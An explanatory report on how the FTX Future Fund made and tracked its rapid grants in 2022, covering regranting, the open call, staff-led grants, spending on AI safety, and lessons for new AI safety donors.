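# The FTX Future Fund's Rapid Grantmaking in 2022 and Its Lessons for New AI Safety Donors

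## What was the Future Fund, and why was it in a hurry?

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on 28 February 2022 and ended that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had made its main donor rich, went bankrupt. In those months, a handful of staff set out to give away at least $100 million, some of it for work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). People who own shares in AI companies may soon give far larger sums to the same causes. They would face the same difficulty of spending a great deal of money well and quickly in a field where few people are ready to use it.

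The fund grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members give to global health or farm animal welfare. Others are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a leading moral priority. They worry most about engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The movement also encouraged "earning to give", which means seeking a high income to donate it.

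Sam Bankman-Fried was, on paper, the most successful example of that idea. He decided at 20 to make as much money as he could and give it all away, according to *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). He worked as a trader and then founded FTX. By mid-2022 Forbes put his wealth at $24 billion, a figure that *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* (2022) lists alongside the movement's other large fortune. He gave through the FTX Foundation, to which his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed heavily. The Future Fund was the foundation's arm for long-term causes.

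### The launch

Nick Beckstead was the fund's chief executive. The other founding members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism. In a blog post titled *Announcing the Future Fund*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2022) called Aschenbrenner "a driving force" behind the project.

The four promised to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and "potentially a lot more". They wrote that they could, in principle, deploy up to $1 billion that year. Their areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself. When a reader asked whether the list was ranked, Beckstead replied that it was not and that the team disagreed about the ranking, though its interest in AI and biological risk was firmer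 than in economic growth.

The Future Fund most wanted "massively scalable" projects, meaning ones that could grow to productively spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It asked on the application form how much a project could use each year at its maximum scale. Applicants could request any amount, and both companies and charities could apply.

The team treated the first year as an experiment. Its primary goal was "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models", and it had four models in mind:

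- an open call, in which anyone could apply for money by a deadline
- regranting, which gives outside individuals budgets from which they recommend grants; the first cohort numbered 21, according to *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022)
- large prizes for work the team wanted to see
- recruiting founders for projects that did not yet exist

The team started with the open call and regranting because it could test them quickly with little of its own time, and because outsiders might notice what its four members had missed. The fund had no programme officers, the specialists who run a foundation's giving in a single field. Beckstead and colleagues defended this as a way to learn which fields had good ideas before choosing any. If the decentralised methods failed, they expected to move towards projects the fund would lead itself. They did not define failure in the announcement,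 which is odd because the plan was to run decisive tests.

### How large was $100 million?

The Future Fund's planned giving was very large for these causes. The dominant funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (Lindmark, 2022) put Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving at around $100 million a year. On that estimate, the Future Fund's minimum would match that amount, and its theoretical maximum would be ten times as much. A single "massively scalable" project at the upper end of the range could have used as much each year as Open Philanthropy gave to all longtermist work.

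Lindmark called these sums napkin maths, but Open Philanthropy's own accounts point to the same order of magnitude. Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021, according to Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, and much of that went to global health. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* puts the 2022 total at over $650 million and the longtermist share of all Open Philanthropy's funding up to that point at roughly 30%. If that share held in 2022, longtermist causes received about $200 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

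Partway through 2022, a reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data* (2022) attributed $97 million of the $139.5 million in longtermist grants then on record to FTX, the newer funder, and $42.5 million to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants after a long delay, so its real share was larger.

Funding for AI safety alone was smaller still. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that effective altruist donors spent about $40 million on it worldwide in 2019. By spending even half of its minimum budget on AI safety, the Future Fund would have exceeded that total.

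### The case for spending quickly

The argument for haste began with the fact that donors had committed far more money to effective altruism than they were giving away. In *Is effective altruism growing?*, published in July 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, put the committed total at about $46 billion and found that it had grown by some 37% a year since 2015. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median view was that 3% would be right, which on Todd's total means almost $1.4 billion a year.

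Todd called the imbalance a "funding overhang", meaning that money had grown faster than the number of people who could put it to use. He illustrated it with figures he admitted were partly made up. In his example, donors employ 30% of the movement's active members at $100,000 each and can draw 2% a year from their capital without shrinking it.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
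| Active members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of employing 30% of members | $75 million | $225 million |
| Left over each year | $125 million | $775 million |

The number of people triples and the surplus grows sixfold. This result depends on the money paying only for people inside the movement. Todd granted that funders could also pay outsiders, such as academics, but thought they would then miss some of the best projects, which need people who share the movement's outlook. He concluded that one more good grantmaker or founder could easily allow funders to spend millions of dollars that would otherwise stay invested.

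By May 2022 the movement appeared to have more money to give. In an essay that month, MacAskill cited Bankman-Fried's $24 billion and calculated that the movement would have to give away about $2 billion a year just to spend the return on its assets, at 5% after inflation. He estimated that the Future Fund might give $300 million in 2022, which would be $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on Bankman-Fried and Wang's wealth alone. MacAskill thought one pair of billionaire donors might have been a fluke, but the rise of FTX had produced a second fortune on that scale, which suggested to him that more would come. He expected the movement's total assets to keep growing.

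MacAskill's essay also argued for spending more on recruiting people, but the argument has held up poorly. He estimated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion by spending about $200 million on its own growth, a return of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried's paper fortune could account for most of that $30 billion, though MacAskill thought the return looked very good even without FTX.

Beliefs about when transformative AI would arrive added urgency. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as deeply as the industrial revolution did. MacAskill wrote that anyone who expected it within their lifetime should spend faster than a donor who saw no special danger ahead. Money that arrives after the decisive period can't affect what happens during it.

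MacAskill also feared that funders would be too timid, because people criticise an organisation that wastes money but hardly ever criticise anyone for failing to found one that should have existed. He used a simple calculation to argue for trying things. In his example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, at a total cost of $10 million. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but the last reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next-best use of the money. That gain is worth $20 million, twice what the search cost. The arithmetic is sound, but the funder gets this gain only if it can recognise the one success and still has the $100 million to spend on it.

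Within a day of the launch announcement, a reader named Keith Wynroe asked the team what the Future Fund would add if Open Philanthropy already had more money than projects. Beckstead answered that the two funders had very similar worldviews, but that the open call, regranting and prizes might start projects that would not have happened otherwise. The case for a second large funder therefore depended entirely on these methods, since a new fund that only bid for the same projects would have added little. Berger later confirmed Wynroe's premise, writing that the size and number of good opportunities had historically limited Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending more than money had.

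### The case for patience

Todd himself listed reasons for donors to hold money back: they can learn more about how to spend it, build up staff who can judge grants, and earn a return. Open Philanthropy had deliberately done this. Its grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, as 80,000 Hours recounted, and it then held them level for several years while it reviewed its results and hired. The Future Fund proposed to give away more than $100 million in its first ten months.

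MacAskill was more sympathetic to waiting to give than most of his colleagues. He did not think the coming decade was dramatically more likely to be a turning point in history than the decade starting in 2072, and he believed that knowledge of how to do good was improving every year. He cited a simple model by the economist Phil Trammell in which a donor living at a moderately influential time should spend 2.4% of their resources a year. If influence stays level for fifty years and then drops to a tenth of that level, the figure is 0.83%. MacAskill meant these numbers only as illustrations, but one is above and the other below the 1% that donors were already giving. In a model like this, the case for dramatically increasing giving depends almost entirely on how soon the donor expects the danger to come.

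MacAskill set out what he saw as the strongest objections to a rapid increase:

- Funders might do it badly and harm the movement's culture in ways that are hard to reverse.
- A moment might come when enormous sums were suddenly worth spending, for example on computing power shortly before the arrival of human-level AI, or on the response to a catastrophic pandemic.
- The returns might fall away very fast as spending rose.

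The last of these is a question of absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money a field can use in a given time before the value of each further dollar drops sharply. Nobody had measured it for AI safety in 2022. MacAskill still favored giving much more, partly because a funder that is set up for large-scale giving can choose to hold back, whereas one that isn't cannot spend quickly when it needs to. He also admitted that, apart from any concern for impact, it felt wrong to him to sit on so much money in a world with so much suffering.

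The weakest part of the case for speed was the funding itself. Of the $46 billion Todd estimated, $39 billion came from two fortunes, Moskovitz's and the FTX founders'. Todd warned that the value of FTX "could easily fall 80%" if markets crashed or a competitor displaced it, and that the founders could not sell much of their stake without driving down its price. He later said in a talk, published by 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, that his figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. MacAskill also wrote that the available money could shrink by a lot over the next five years, "especially if FTX crashes".

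It took six months. Open Philanthropy's assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, as Berger reported, so the overhang was shrinking fast even before FTX failed.

Waiting also had risks, since a donor who held on to a fortune in FTX shares would have lost all of it and funded nothing. When a fortune is fragile, the donor has reason to convert shares into cash or grants early, and grantees have just as much reason not to build lasting budgets on those grants. The public case for haste in 2022 was mostly about how much money there was, and much less about how likely it was to still be there the following year.

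### From launch to bankruptcy

- 28 February 2022: Beckstead's team announces the fund, opens the call for applications and starts the regranting programme.
- 7 March: a competition for new project ideas closes.
- 21 March: the open call closes after three weeks.
- 21 April: Beckstead reports that about 30 of roughly 1,700 applications still await a decision.
- May: MacAskill publishes his essay on the movement's new wealth.
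- September: the FTX Foundation as a whole has given away $160 million, by Forbes's count.
- 11 November: FTX files for bankruptcy, and the fund ends the same month.

In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction and 25-year prison sentence, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*.

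## How did the fund make decisions so quickly?

The Future Fund moved fast mainly because it let outsiders find many of the projects and, in regranting, judge them too. Its four founding members could not have looked closely at hundreds of projects in a few months. They divided the work with outsiders differently in each channel.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the project | An outside regrantor | The applicant | Staff |
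| Who judged its merits | Mainly the regrantor | Two reviewers, plus specialists for most winners | Staff, plus specialists where needed |
| Usual time to a decision | 72 hours | Two weeks | No published target |
| Average grant by mid-2022 | About $185,000 | About $380,000 | About $2.9 million |

The averages follow from totals that Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) published in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*.

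### Regranting

Bankman-Fried explained the appeal of regranting in *Sam Bankman-Fried*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel. A fund that gives away $100 million in grants of $25,000 has 4,000 grants to study, and his team could not think carefully about each one. Yet he believed that small grants sometimes do the most good per dollar, for example by paying for an office and two salaries during a new organisation's first six months. Fifty or a hundred outside regrantors could find such projects close to them. He added that this would reduce the fund's bias towards people its staff happened to know. The regrantors would still favour people they knew, but a hundred regrantors know more people than four staff members do.

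The team designed the core of the programme in early January 2022 and began a pilot with the first cohort of regrantors in late February. It fully launched the programme in early April, with more than 100 regrantors and more than 50 grant recommenders, who could suggest grants but had no budget. Beckstead (2022) wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that the team spent much of the time between January and April consulting people and changing the design to limit harm.

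The fund set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to use by the end of September. That averages roughly $1 million each, but budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more regrantors near the bottom than the top. In February the team had expected budgets to start at around $250,000.

Aschenbrenner and Beckstead looked for regrantors with relevant expertise, varied networks and good judgement about people and projects (*The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). They tended to favour those who did not already have easy access to money, and they warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would get no budget. Anyone could apply by recommending at least one grant and filling in a short form.

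Regrantors worked almost entirely alone. They had to come up with their own ideas, handle all contact with grantees and take responsibility for the quality of their choices. The fund gave them some written guidance, screened their recommendations and paid the grantees.

Staff presumed they would approve each recommendation, so a regrantor didn't have to persuade them that a project was good. They screened mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest, bad effects on the effective altruism community, and any clash with the fund's charitable mission or tax-exempt status. They were also less willing to fund organisations that effective altruist funders already supported routinely, because they wanted to find new things. They usually finished screening within 72 hours.

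Regrantors could give money to people they knew. A donor who already made grants for AI alignment told Aschenbrenner and Beckstead that a ban on this would have blocked several of the donor's most promising grants, found through personal connections. Aschenbrenner replied that a diverse network was part of what made a regrantor effective. Regrantors had to disclose any conflict of interest, and the fund could reject a grant because of it. This safeguard depended heavily on regrantors being candid about their relationships.

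The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had started, and staff could increase the budgets of regrantors whose work they liked. Paying for volume encourages regrantors to spend, as does a budget that expires after six months. Rewarding them for projects the fund later supports encourages them to choose carefully, though it favours regrantors who share the staff's taste as much as those with good judgment.

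The fund chose regrantors and their roles partly at random. Beckstead said the team had done this partly for fairness and partly to lower the "expressive stakes", since people can infer less about the fund's opinion of them from a lottery. The team also wanted to try several versions of the programme. Parker Whitfill, a reader of the June update, suggested that the fund could use the randomness in its choice of regrantors to learn which kinds of grantmaker make better grants. Economists often study courts that assign judges to cases at random for a similar reason, because they can then learn about the judges from differences in outcomes.

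### The open call

Applicants to the open call proposed their own projects, so staff could not defer to a recommender. Staff tried to save time by telling applicants what they wanted and asking for little information. Beckstead and colleagues argued at the launch that quick and easy funding would also make their experiments more decisive, presumably because if few good projects appeared, red tape would not be the reason.

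The team published a long list of projects it hoped to fund. It offered $5,000 for each new idea it liked enough to add, as Beckstead (2022) announced in *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*. The application was a Google form, and Beckstead asked people to keep their answers brief. One question was about the most impressive thing the applicant had done in their career. Founders of organisations less than a year old also sent a one-minute video, following guidelines from Y Combinator, a company that backs start-ups.

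One reader of the launch announcement worried that a small team judging many short proposals quickly would rely on applicants' reputations. Well-known people at elite universities or established effective altruist organisations would then win more often, and good applicants from elsewhere might stop trying. The question about applicants' impressive achievements made this more likely, although it also gave unknown applicants a chance to show their ability.

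The short form caused trouble for universities, whose procedures are slow. Research offices at several University of California campuses needed the foundation's full name, its address or proof of its charitable status before they could process a proposal. One was still asking in mid-June. Part of the difficulty was that the fund could pay in several ways, including through a non-profit company or a board member's donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor recommends gifts. Beckstead said the Future Fund would choose case by case. It also capped universities' overhead charges at 10% of a project's direct costs, copying Open Philanthropy's policy.

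Applicants had three weeks to apply. One reader of the fund's June update doubted that this gave people outside effective altruism, especially those with full-time jobs, enough time to develop a fundable plan. Another had followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but didn't hear of the fund until mid-April, more than three weeks after applications closed. A short window favours people who already have a plan and know the funder's interests, and most of the applications the staff found interesting came from people already in effective altruism or its fields.

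The fund aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. The team wrote on its website that it would probably approve a request for under $1 million within a week if staff understood the project, liked it and saw no potential for major harm. Larger grants, and grants that affected whole communities, would get a customised process.

Two people reviewed every application, according to Beckstead, and the team also consulted two or more specialists on most of those it funded. Few applications won funding without a high score from the first reviewer. First reviewers gave 6 out of 10 or higher to 20% of the roughly 1,700 applications, or about 340, and the fund supported 18% of those, which accounts for about 61 of its 69 open-call grants. Almost a thousand applications scored below 4, and the fund supported a handful of them at most.

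Staff could therefore reject most applications quickly, and they also approved some obvious winners quickly. They spent much of their time debating borderline cases, many of which were probably among the roughly 280 applications that scored 6 or higher but still failed.

The scores cannot show whether the first reviewers were right, because a good project with a low first score had almost no chance to prove itself. Whitfill proposed that the fund test part of this by waiting a few years and then comparing projects that had narrowly won money with those that had narrowly missed it. The two groups would have been about equally promising at the start, so any later difference would be a fair estimate of the money's effect.

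The team met its target for a large majority of applications. About 12%, from around 200 applicants, took longer, some considerably so, because they were complex, large, close to the deadline or in a field the staff did not know well. Some of the fund's emails also bounced or landed in spam folders. One applicant who expected to hear from the fund by 20 April was still waiting on 10 May. Another reader told Beckstead that the missed deadlines suggested the fund had misjudged either its own capacity or the difficulty of the work. Beckstead pointed out that the website had allowed for exceptions, but conceded that perhaps the team should have communicated more carefully.

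### Staff-led grants

Staff-led grants began with a project that someone on the team knew about and thought was a good idea. Beckstead and colleagues described these grants as a continuation of work Beckstead had long done at Open Philanthropy, rather than a test of a new method. Any speed here probably came from experience and from already knowing the organisations.

These grants were much larger than the others. By mid-June they made up more than half of the money the fund had committed, although the new, fast methods had handled most of the grants by number. One of the largest, $15 million to the grantmaking organisation Longview Philanthropy, was a form of regranting, since Longview would choose the final recipients. The fund was testing whether it could delegate to an institution as well as to individuals.

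### The approval steps

By May 2022 some people in the movement believed that the fund approved grants with hardly any scrutiny. Beckstead summed up their impression as "YOLO #sendit", internet slang for acting first and thinking later, and said it was inaccurate. He listed what happened before a typical grant went out:

1. A staff member or regrantor recommends the grant.
2. A staff member screens it for red flags. Where necessary, the team discusses legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other funders' work, harm to the community and other dangers in dedicated Slack channels.
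3. Technical experts review it, if the subject calls for them.
4. Another staff member endorses it.
5. Someone reviews it independently and gives final approval.

For regrants, the process focused mainly on possible harm, and any advice on improving the grant was optional. Beckstead said staff usually found a way to make a good grant, and that the discussion often reduced its risks. The team also kept adjusting the process. After people complained about grants for building the effective altruism community, the team began to treat those grants as more sensitive.

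This was a fair amount of checking for grants that often took only days. But the team was tiny, and Beckstead did not say who gave final approval. Unless that person came from outside the team, the same few colleagues who had chosen the strategy together also approved almost every grant. The five steps covered the grant and the people receiving it, but not the risk that the donor's money would disappear.

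When a reader, Michael St Jules, asked whether staff also estimated the costs and benefits of each grant, Beckstead said they tended to make rough calculations when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund a particular field. This happened in a minority of decisions. For many other applications, he kept in mind his standard estimates of how large each existential risk was (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and how readily people could reduce it. His views were similar to those of the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice*, but the fund had no standardised or carefully explained numbers of its own. Beckstead gave a lot of weight to how fast a grantee's budget could reasonably grow, whether the grantee was working on a key problem, and how concrete and promising the plans were.

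Saving the calculations for disputes is sensible when time is short, but colleagues with similar views can agree on a mistaken grant and never write down the numbers that might have exposed the mistake. St Jules also worried that outsiders would have to reconstruct the fund's reasoning before they could criticise a grant, and that most wouldn't bother. Another reader had made such estimates for a different grantmaker and decided against showing them to applicants, because a key input was the applicants' competence, which was awkward to share with anyone who had scored badly. St Jules replied that a funder could leave that number out, or publish estimates only for the successful applicants.

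Bankman-Fried described a more thorough system when Patel asked him about adverse selection. A fund that makes applying easy and supports what others won't may attract projects that other funders had good reason to refuse. Bankman-Fried said the fund looked deeply into all of its large grants and random samples of the small ones, and had seen no obvious signs of the problem. Random sampling would be a good way to check, because a funder can learn a lot about thousands of small grants by studying a few of them properly. But Beckstead did not mention sampling when he described the process in May, and he and his colleagues did not mention it in June.

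### One grant from start to finish

Braden Leach was a law student at Berkeley who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. A regrantor came across the paper, found it promising and offered to fund him to work full-time on biosecurity policy. Leach also had an offer from a law firm and needed to decide soon. The regrantor recommended a grant of $175,000, and the fund approved it within 24 hours. Leach accepted the grant and went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to research and write.

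Before the 24 hours began, the regrantor had already read the paper, formed an opinion of its author and approached him about a different career. Staff at the fund then had to ask whether the grant could do harm, and they probably saw few reasons to worry about a junior researcher writing about policy at an established university centre. They did not have to decide for themselves whether Leach was worth $175,000, the most the fund had paid for any of its 30 or more training and career-change grants. The smallest was $1,450.

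With a two-week process, the fund might well have lost him to the law firm, and it would have missed him in the open call unless he had thought to apply. But Beckstead and colleagues chose this case to show why speed mattered, so it is probably one of their clearest examples. Few grantees have a competing offer about to expire. For someone starting a research project or a new organisation, an answer in two weeks may be almost as good as one the next day.

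### Who did the work, and what the fund skipped

Reviewing each of the 1,700 applications twice would mean 3,400 readings. If the four founding members and a dozen advisers had shared them equally, each would have read more than 200, or about 15 a day for two weeks, while staff were also expanding the regranting programme. Beckstead said that the fund frequently consulted more than a dozen outside advisers, and that people at Open Philanthropy had been especially helpful. Their help presumably caught mistakes, but it also means that the fund was relying on Open Philanthropy's judgement, so its decisions were less independent than its separate source of money suggested.

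Beckstead was in less of a hurry to hire than to spend because, he told a reader, early hires shape an organisation's culture and direction. By the end of June the fund had hired one more person, Avital Balwit, and made an offer to another. It gave rejected applicants almost no feedback, and Beckstead cited the shortage of staff as one reason.

Regranting did the most to ease that shortage. Beckstead and colleagues estimated that it took less than half as much of their team's time per dollar as the open call. That estimate leaves out the hours of more than 100 part-time regrantors and the time about 1,700 applicants spent on the open call. Some of the saving was therefore work that had moved from staff to regrantors, though a funder with plenty of money and few staff may be happy with that arrangement.

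The most important check the fund gave up was an independent judgement of whether a regrant was worth making. Its screening could stop a harmful grant but would usually let through a useless, harmless one. The team estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects it would probably have been happy to fund without deferring so much. On that estimate, roughly $6 million of the first $31 million depended on trusting the regrantor over the staff's own view. Some of that money may have been wasted, but those grants were also where regranting could add the most. A regrantor who proposes only projects the staff already like saves them the search but doesn't correct their blind spots.

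How much checking a funder needs depends partly on who else is funding the field. Ian David Moss, commenting on Beckstead's post, compared the Future Fund with Fast Grants, an earlier programme known for quick decisions on scientific research. He argued that Fast Grants could operate loosely because it was tiny compared with the US National Institutes of Health, which provided more than $40 billion a year. The FTX Foundation was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism, so it was building the system that others would depend on. Moss wanted the fund to be as ambitious about vetting, communication and later evaluation as it was about results, without slowing down or spending less.

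Moss was right that the fund had the money for this, but Beckstead's caution about hiring made it hard to do quickly. The team left much of the evaluation for later. In June it was still working on a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants, and it planned to review the quality of the regrants more systematically in October, the month before FTX collapsed.

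## How much went out, and which methods worked?

The staff's June 2022 update is the most detailed account of the fund's spending. By the middle of that month, the fund had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments. It had passed its $100 million minimum for the year in under four months, and staff expected to make another $25 million in grants soon.

| | Grants | Money | Share of money | Grants of $500,000 or more | Money in those grants |
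|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 23% | 11 | $23 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 20% | 14 | $15 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 55% | 16 | $71 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | | 41 | $109 million |

Beckstead and colleagues rounded their figures, so the columns do not add up exactly. They gave the open call's total as $26 million in one place and $27 million in another.

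### A few large grants took most of the money

Most of the fund's money went to a few dozen large projects, although most of its grants were small. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up 83% of the money, while the 119 grants of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million.

Regranting was almost as lopsided, with eleven regrants accounting for about three-quarters of the money in that channel. The largest that the staff named was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Another $2 million went to launching the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters.

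Staff moved more than half of all the money with 25 grants. Five of the largest were:

- $15 million to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy
- about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups
- a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a start-up testing a Covid-19 vaccine against all variants of the virus
- $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which gives scholarships to talented high school students
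- $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an office for effective altruist organisations

These five add up to $46 million, about a third of what the fund had committed. Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism together received almost as much as all 168 regrants.

The staff expected their own grants to bring some easy wins and a good return on their time. They also expected that this channel would not grow massively, and that other funders would largely have paid for the best projects anyway. In June they reported that things had gone much as expected.

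That result weakens the case for the fund, which rested on starting projects that would not otherwise have happened. If Open Philanthropy would have funded the best of these projects anyway, the Future Fund mostly saved Open Philanthropy money when it already had plenty.

### What AI received

AI received about $20 million, or 15% of the total. Biological risk received more, and so did the effective altruism community itself.

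| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 grants, $11 million | 15 grants, $5 million | 1 grant, $5 million | 76 grants, $20 million |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 grants, $1 million | 16 grants, $12 million | 3 grants, $18 million | 30 grants, $30 million |
| Effective altruism | 41 grants, $7 million | 10 grants, $3 million | 10 grants, $24 million | 61 grants, $34 million |

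In AI, regrantors made 60 of the 76 grants and supplied more than half of the money, while staff made only one grant of their own. In the other two areas, staff supplied at least 60% of the money. The overall totals therefore understate how much regranting mattered in AI, so a new donor who cares mainly about AI safety should be careful with them.

AI grants were also small, averaging about $260,000, compared with $1 million for biological risk. Without Ought, the average AI regrant was about $100,000. Much of this money supported people entering the field. Regrantors gave more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. They also committed up to $490,000 to a nine-week summer programme that would teach up to 100 students about machine learning and its safety.

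One likely reason the grants were small is that Open Philanthropy already supported the field's larger organisations, such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes. Some spending on AI safety may also have been counted under other categories. For example, Lightcone's office and forum served many people who worked on AI safety, and one $1 million regrant paid for research on both AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers.

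The same overview puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million between February and the start of August. The estimate comes from the fund's database, and it will be too high if the fund failed to pay many of those grants. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* summarises a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. FTX's investment in the AI company Anthropic accounts for $500 million of that, which leaves roughly $30 million for the others, a sum similar to the overview's estimate.

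The Future Fund committed about $30 million to AI safety in about five months, which was less than a third of its total commitments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest funder of AI safety, spent about the same amount on it in all of 2023.

### The total after June

The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to its grants page, as Fortune (2022) reported after the collapse. Forbes gave the same sum for the whole FTX Foundation, but the fund's page is the better source.

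It is unclear whether that sum includes regrants. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher interpreted the fund's pages as showing more than $160 million from staff and at least $50 million more from regrantors (*The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million*, 2022). This is plausible, since the fund listed regrants on a separate page, but a short news item is weak evidence for a $50 million difference.

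How much the fund was slowing down depends on which total is right. If the full total was $160 million, the fund committed about $28 million in the eleven weeks after mid-June, barely more than the $25 million it was already about to approve. If it was $210 million, the fund committed about $78 million in those weeks and had slowed only a little. Both totals are far below the $1 billion the fund had said it could in principle deploy in 2022.

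All of these figures count money promised rather than money paid. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the fund would never pay about $90 million of what it had promised. Subtracting that from the September totals suggests that between $70 million and $120 million reached grantees. The range is rough because the fund updated its list only quarterly and had probably made further commitments by November.

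The list also included grants that organizations had refused. Bloomberg News found that Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had turned down $7.5 million after checking the offer. MITRE, a research non-profit, had declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. In June the fund's staff had listed a MITRE project on the Biological Weapons Convention, apparently the same one, among the useful discoveries from the open call.

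A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later discussion of how new money might affect effective altruism, said the Future Fund awarded $150 million to $200 million in total. Another pointed out that several of the larger recipients were bioscience firms with no clear connection to the movement.

### The open-call funnel

The open call drew about 1,700 applications, and the fund supported 4% of them. The staff published acceptance rates for applications that first reviewers scored at least 4 and at least 6 out of 10, and readers can calculate the number in each band from those rates.

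| First reviewer's score | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| 4 to below 6 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | below 1% |

The published rates are rounded, so the two smallest grant counts could each be off by several. Still, a fifth of the applications produced almost nine-tenths of the grants. The other 1,360 or so produced about eight grants, worth roughly $3 million in total at the open call's average grant size.

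By its own standards, the fund would have lost little by rejecting everything below 6 after a single reading. It might not have saved much time either, because the borderline cases took up so much of the staff's effort.

Beckstead and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. If they ran another open call, they would consider spending less time on borderline cases and having contractors or regrantors do more of the review. They also wanted the application form to ask what funding applicants already had and where else they had applied, presumably because it was hard to tell whether the fund's money would make a difference.

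The 4% acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many good projects existed in any one field, because most applicants were not very focused on the fund's goals. Applications that addressed its top priorities were accepted much more often, though the staff did not publish a rate for them.

The fund had said publicly that anyone could ask for any amount, but it found only 15 AI projects it wanted to support, worth about $5 million in total. Of that, $1.5 million went to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for research on AI alignment with students and collaborators. The other 14 projects shared about $3.5 million.

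Biological risk did far better, with 16 grants worth $12 million. The staff said the open call had introduced them to about as many unfamiliar projects as they expected in biosecurity, but fewer than expected in other fields. Their biosecurity examples included better protective equipment and new ways to sterilise pathogens. One explanation is that universities and companies already employed many scientists and engineers who could work on such problems without changing career. In AI alignment, Levine was the only discovery from the open call that the staff named.

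### How the staff graded their methods

In the June update, the staff listed their hopes for regranting and the open call and reported how each had turned out.

| Method | What the staff hoped for | Result by June |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Promising projects they did not know about | Better than expected |
| | New projects in their areas of interest | Promising, but too early to tell |
| | New people working in those areas | Promising, but too early to tell |
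| | Little obvious waste | Better than expected, but too early to tell |
| | Few harmful or ill-advised proposals | Better than expected |
| | No quarrels over who became a regrantor | Better than expected |
| | Modest demands on staff time | As expected |
| Open call | New projects from sympathetic founders outside the movement | Worse than expected |
| | Ambitious proposals from inside the movement | Somewhat better than expected |
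| | Massively scalable projects | Worse than expected |
| | Projects based on the fund's list of ideas | As expected |
| | Unfamiliar projects in its areas of interest | As expected in biosecurity, worse elsewhere |
| | Modest demands on staff time | Worse than expected |

The Future Fund team was most excited about regranting. They thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected, but still considered its return on time and money reasonable. They had no plans to run another in the next few months.

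The staff gave these grades to their own work and published their expectations only alongside the results, so a reader can't check how demanding the expectations were. Several of regranting's good grades were for avoiding trouble. The programme's purpose was to launch projects and bring in people, and the staff sensibly said it was too early to know how well it had done that.

The open call's worst grade is also questionable. The staff had hoped to hear from technology founders who had read about existential risk and needed only money and encouragement. Few applied, but the three-week window may have been too short for them, so the low response does not show that few such founders exist.

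### Why did regranting do better?

The staff would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, but they would probably have been happy to make most of those grants on their own judgement. Regrantors therefore seem to have helped mainly by finding projects. If so, a funder might try to find projects for less money by asking the public for tips.

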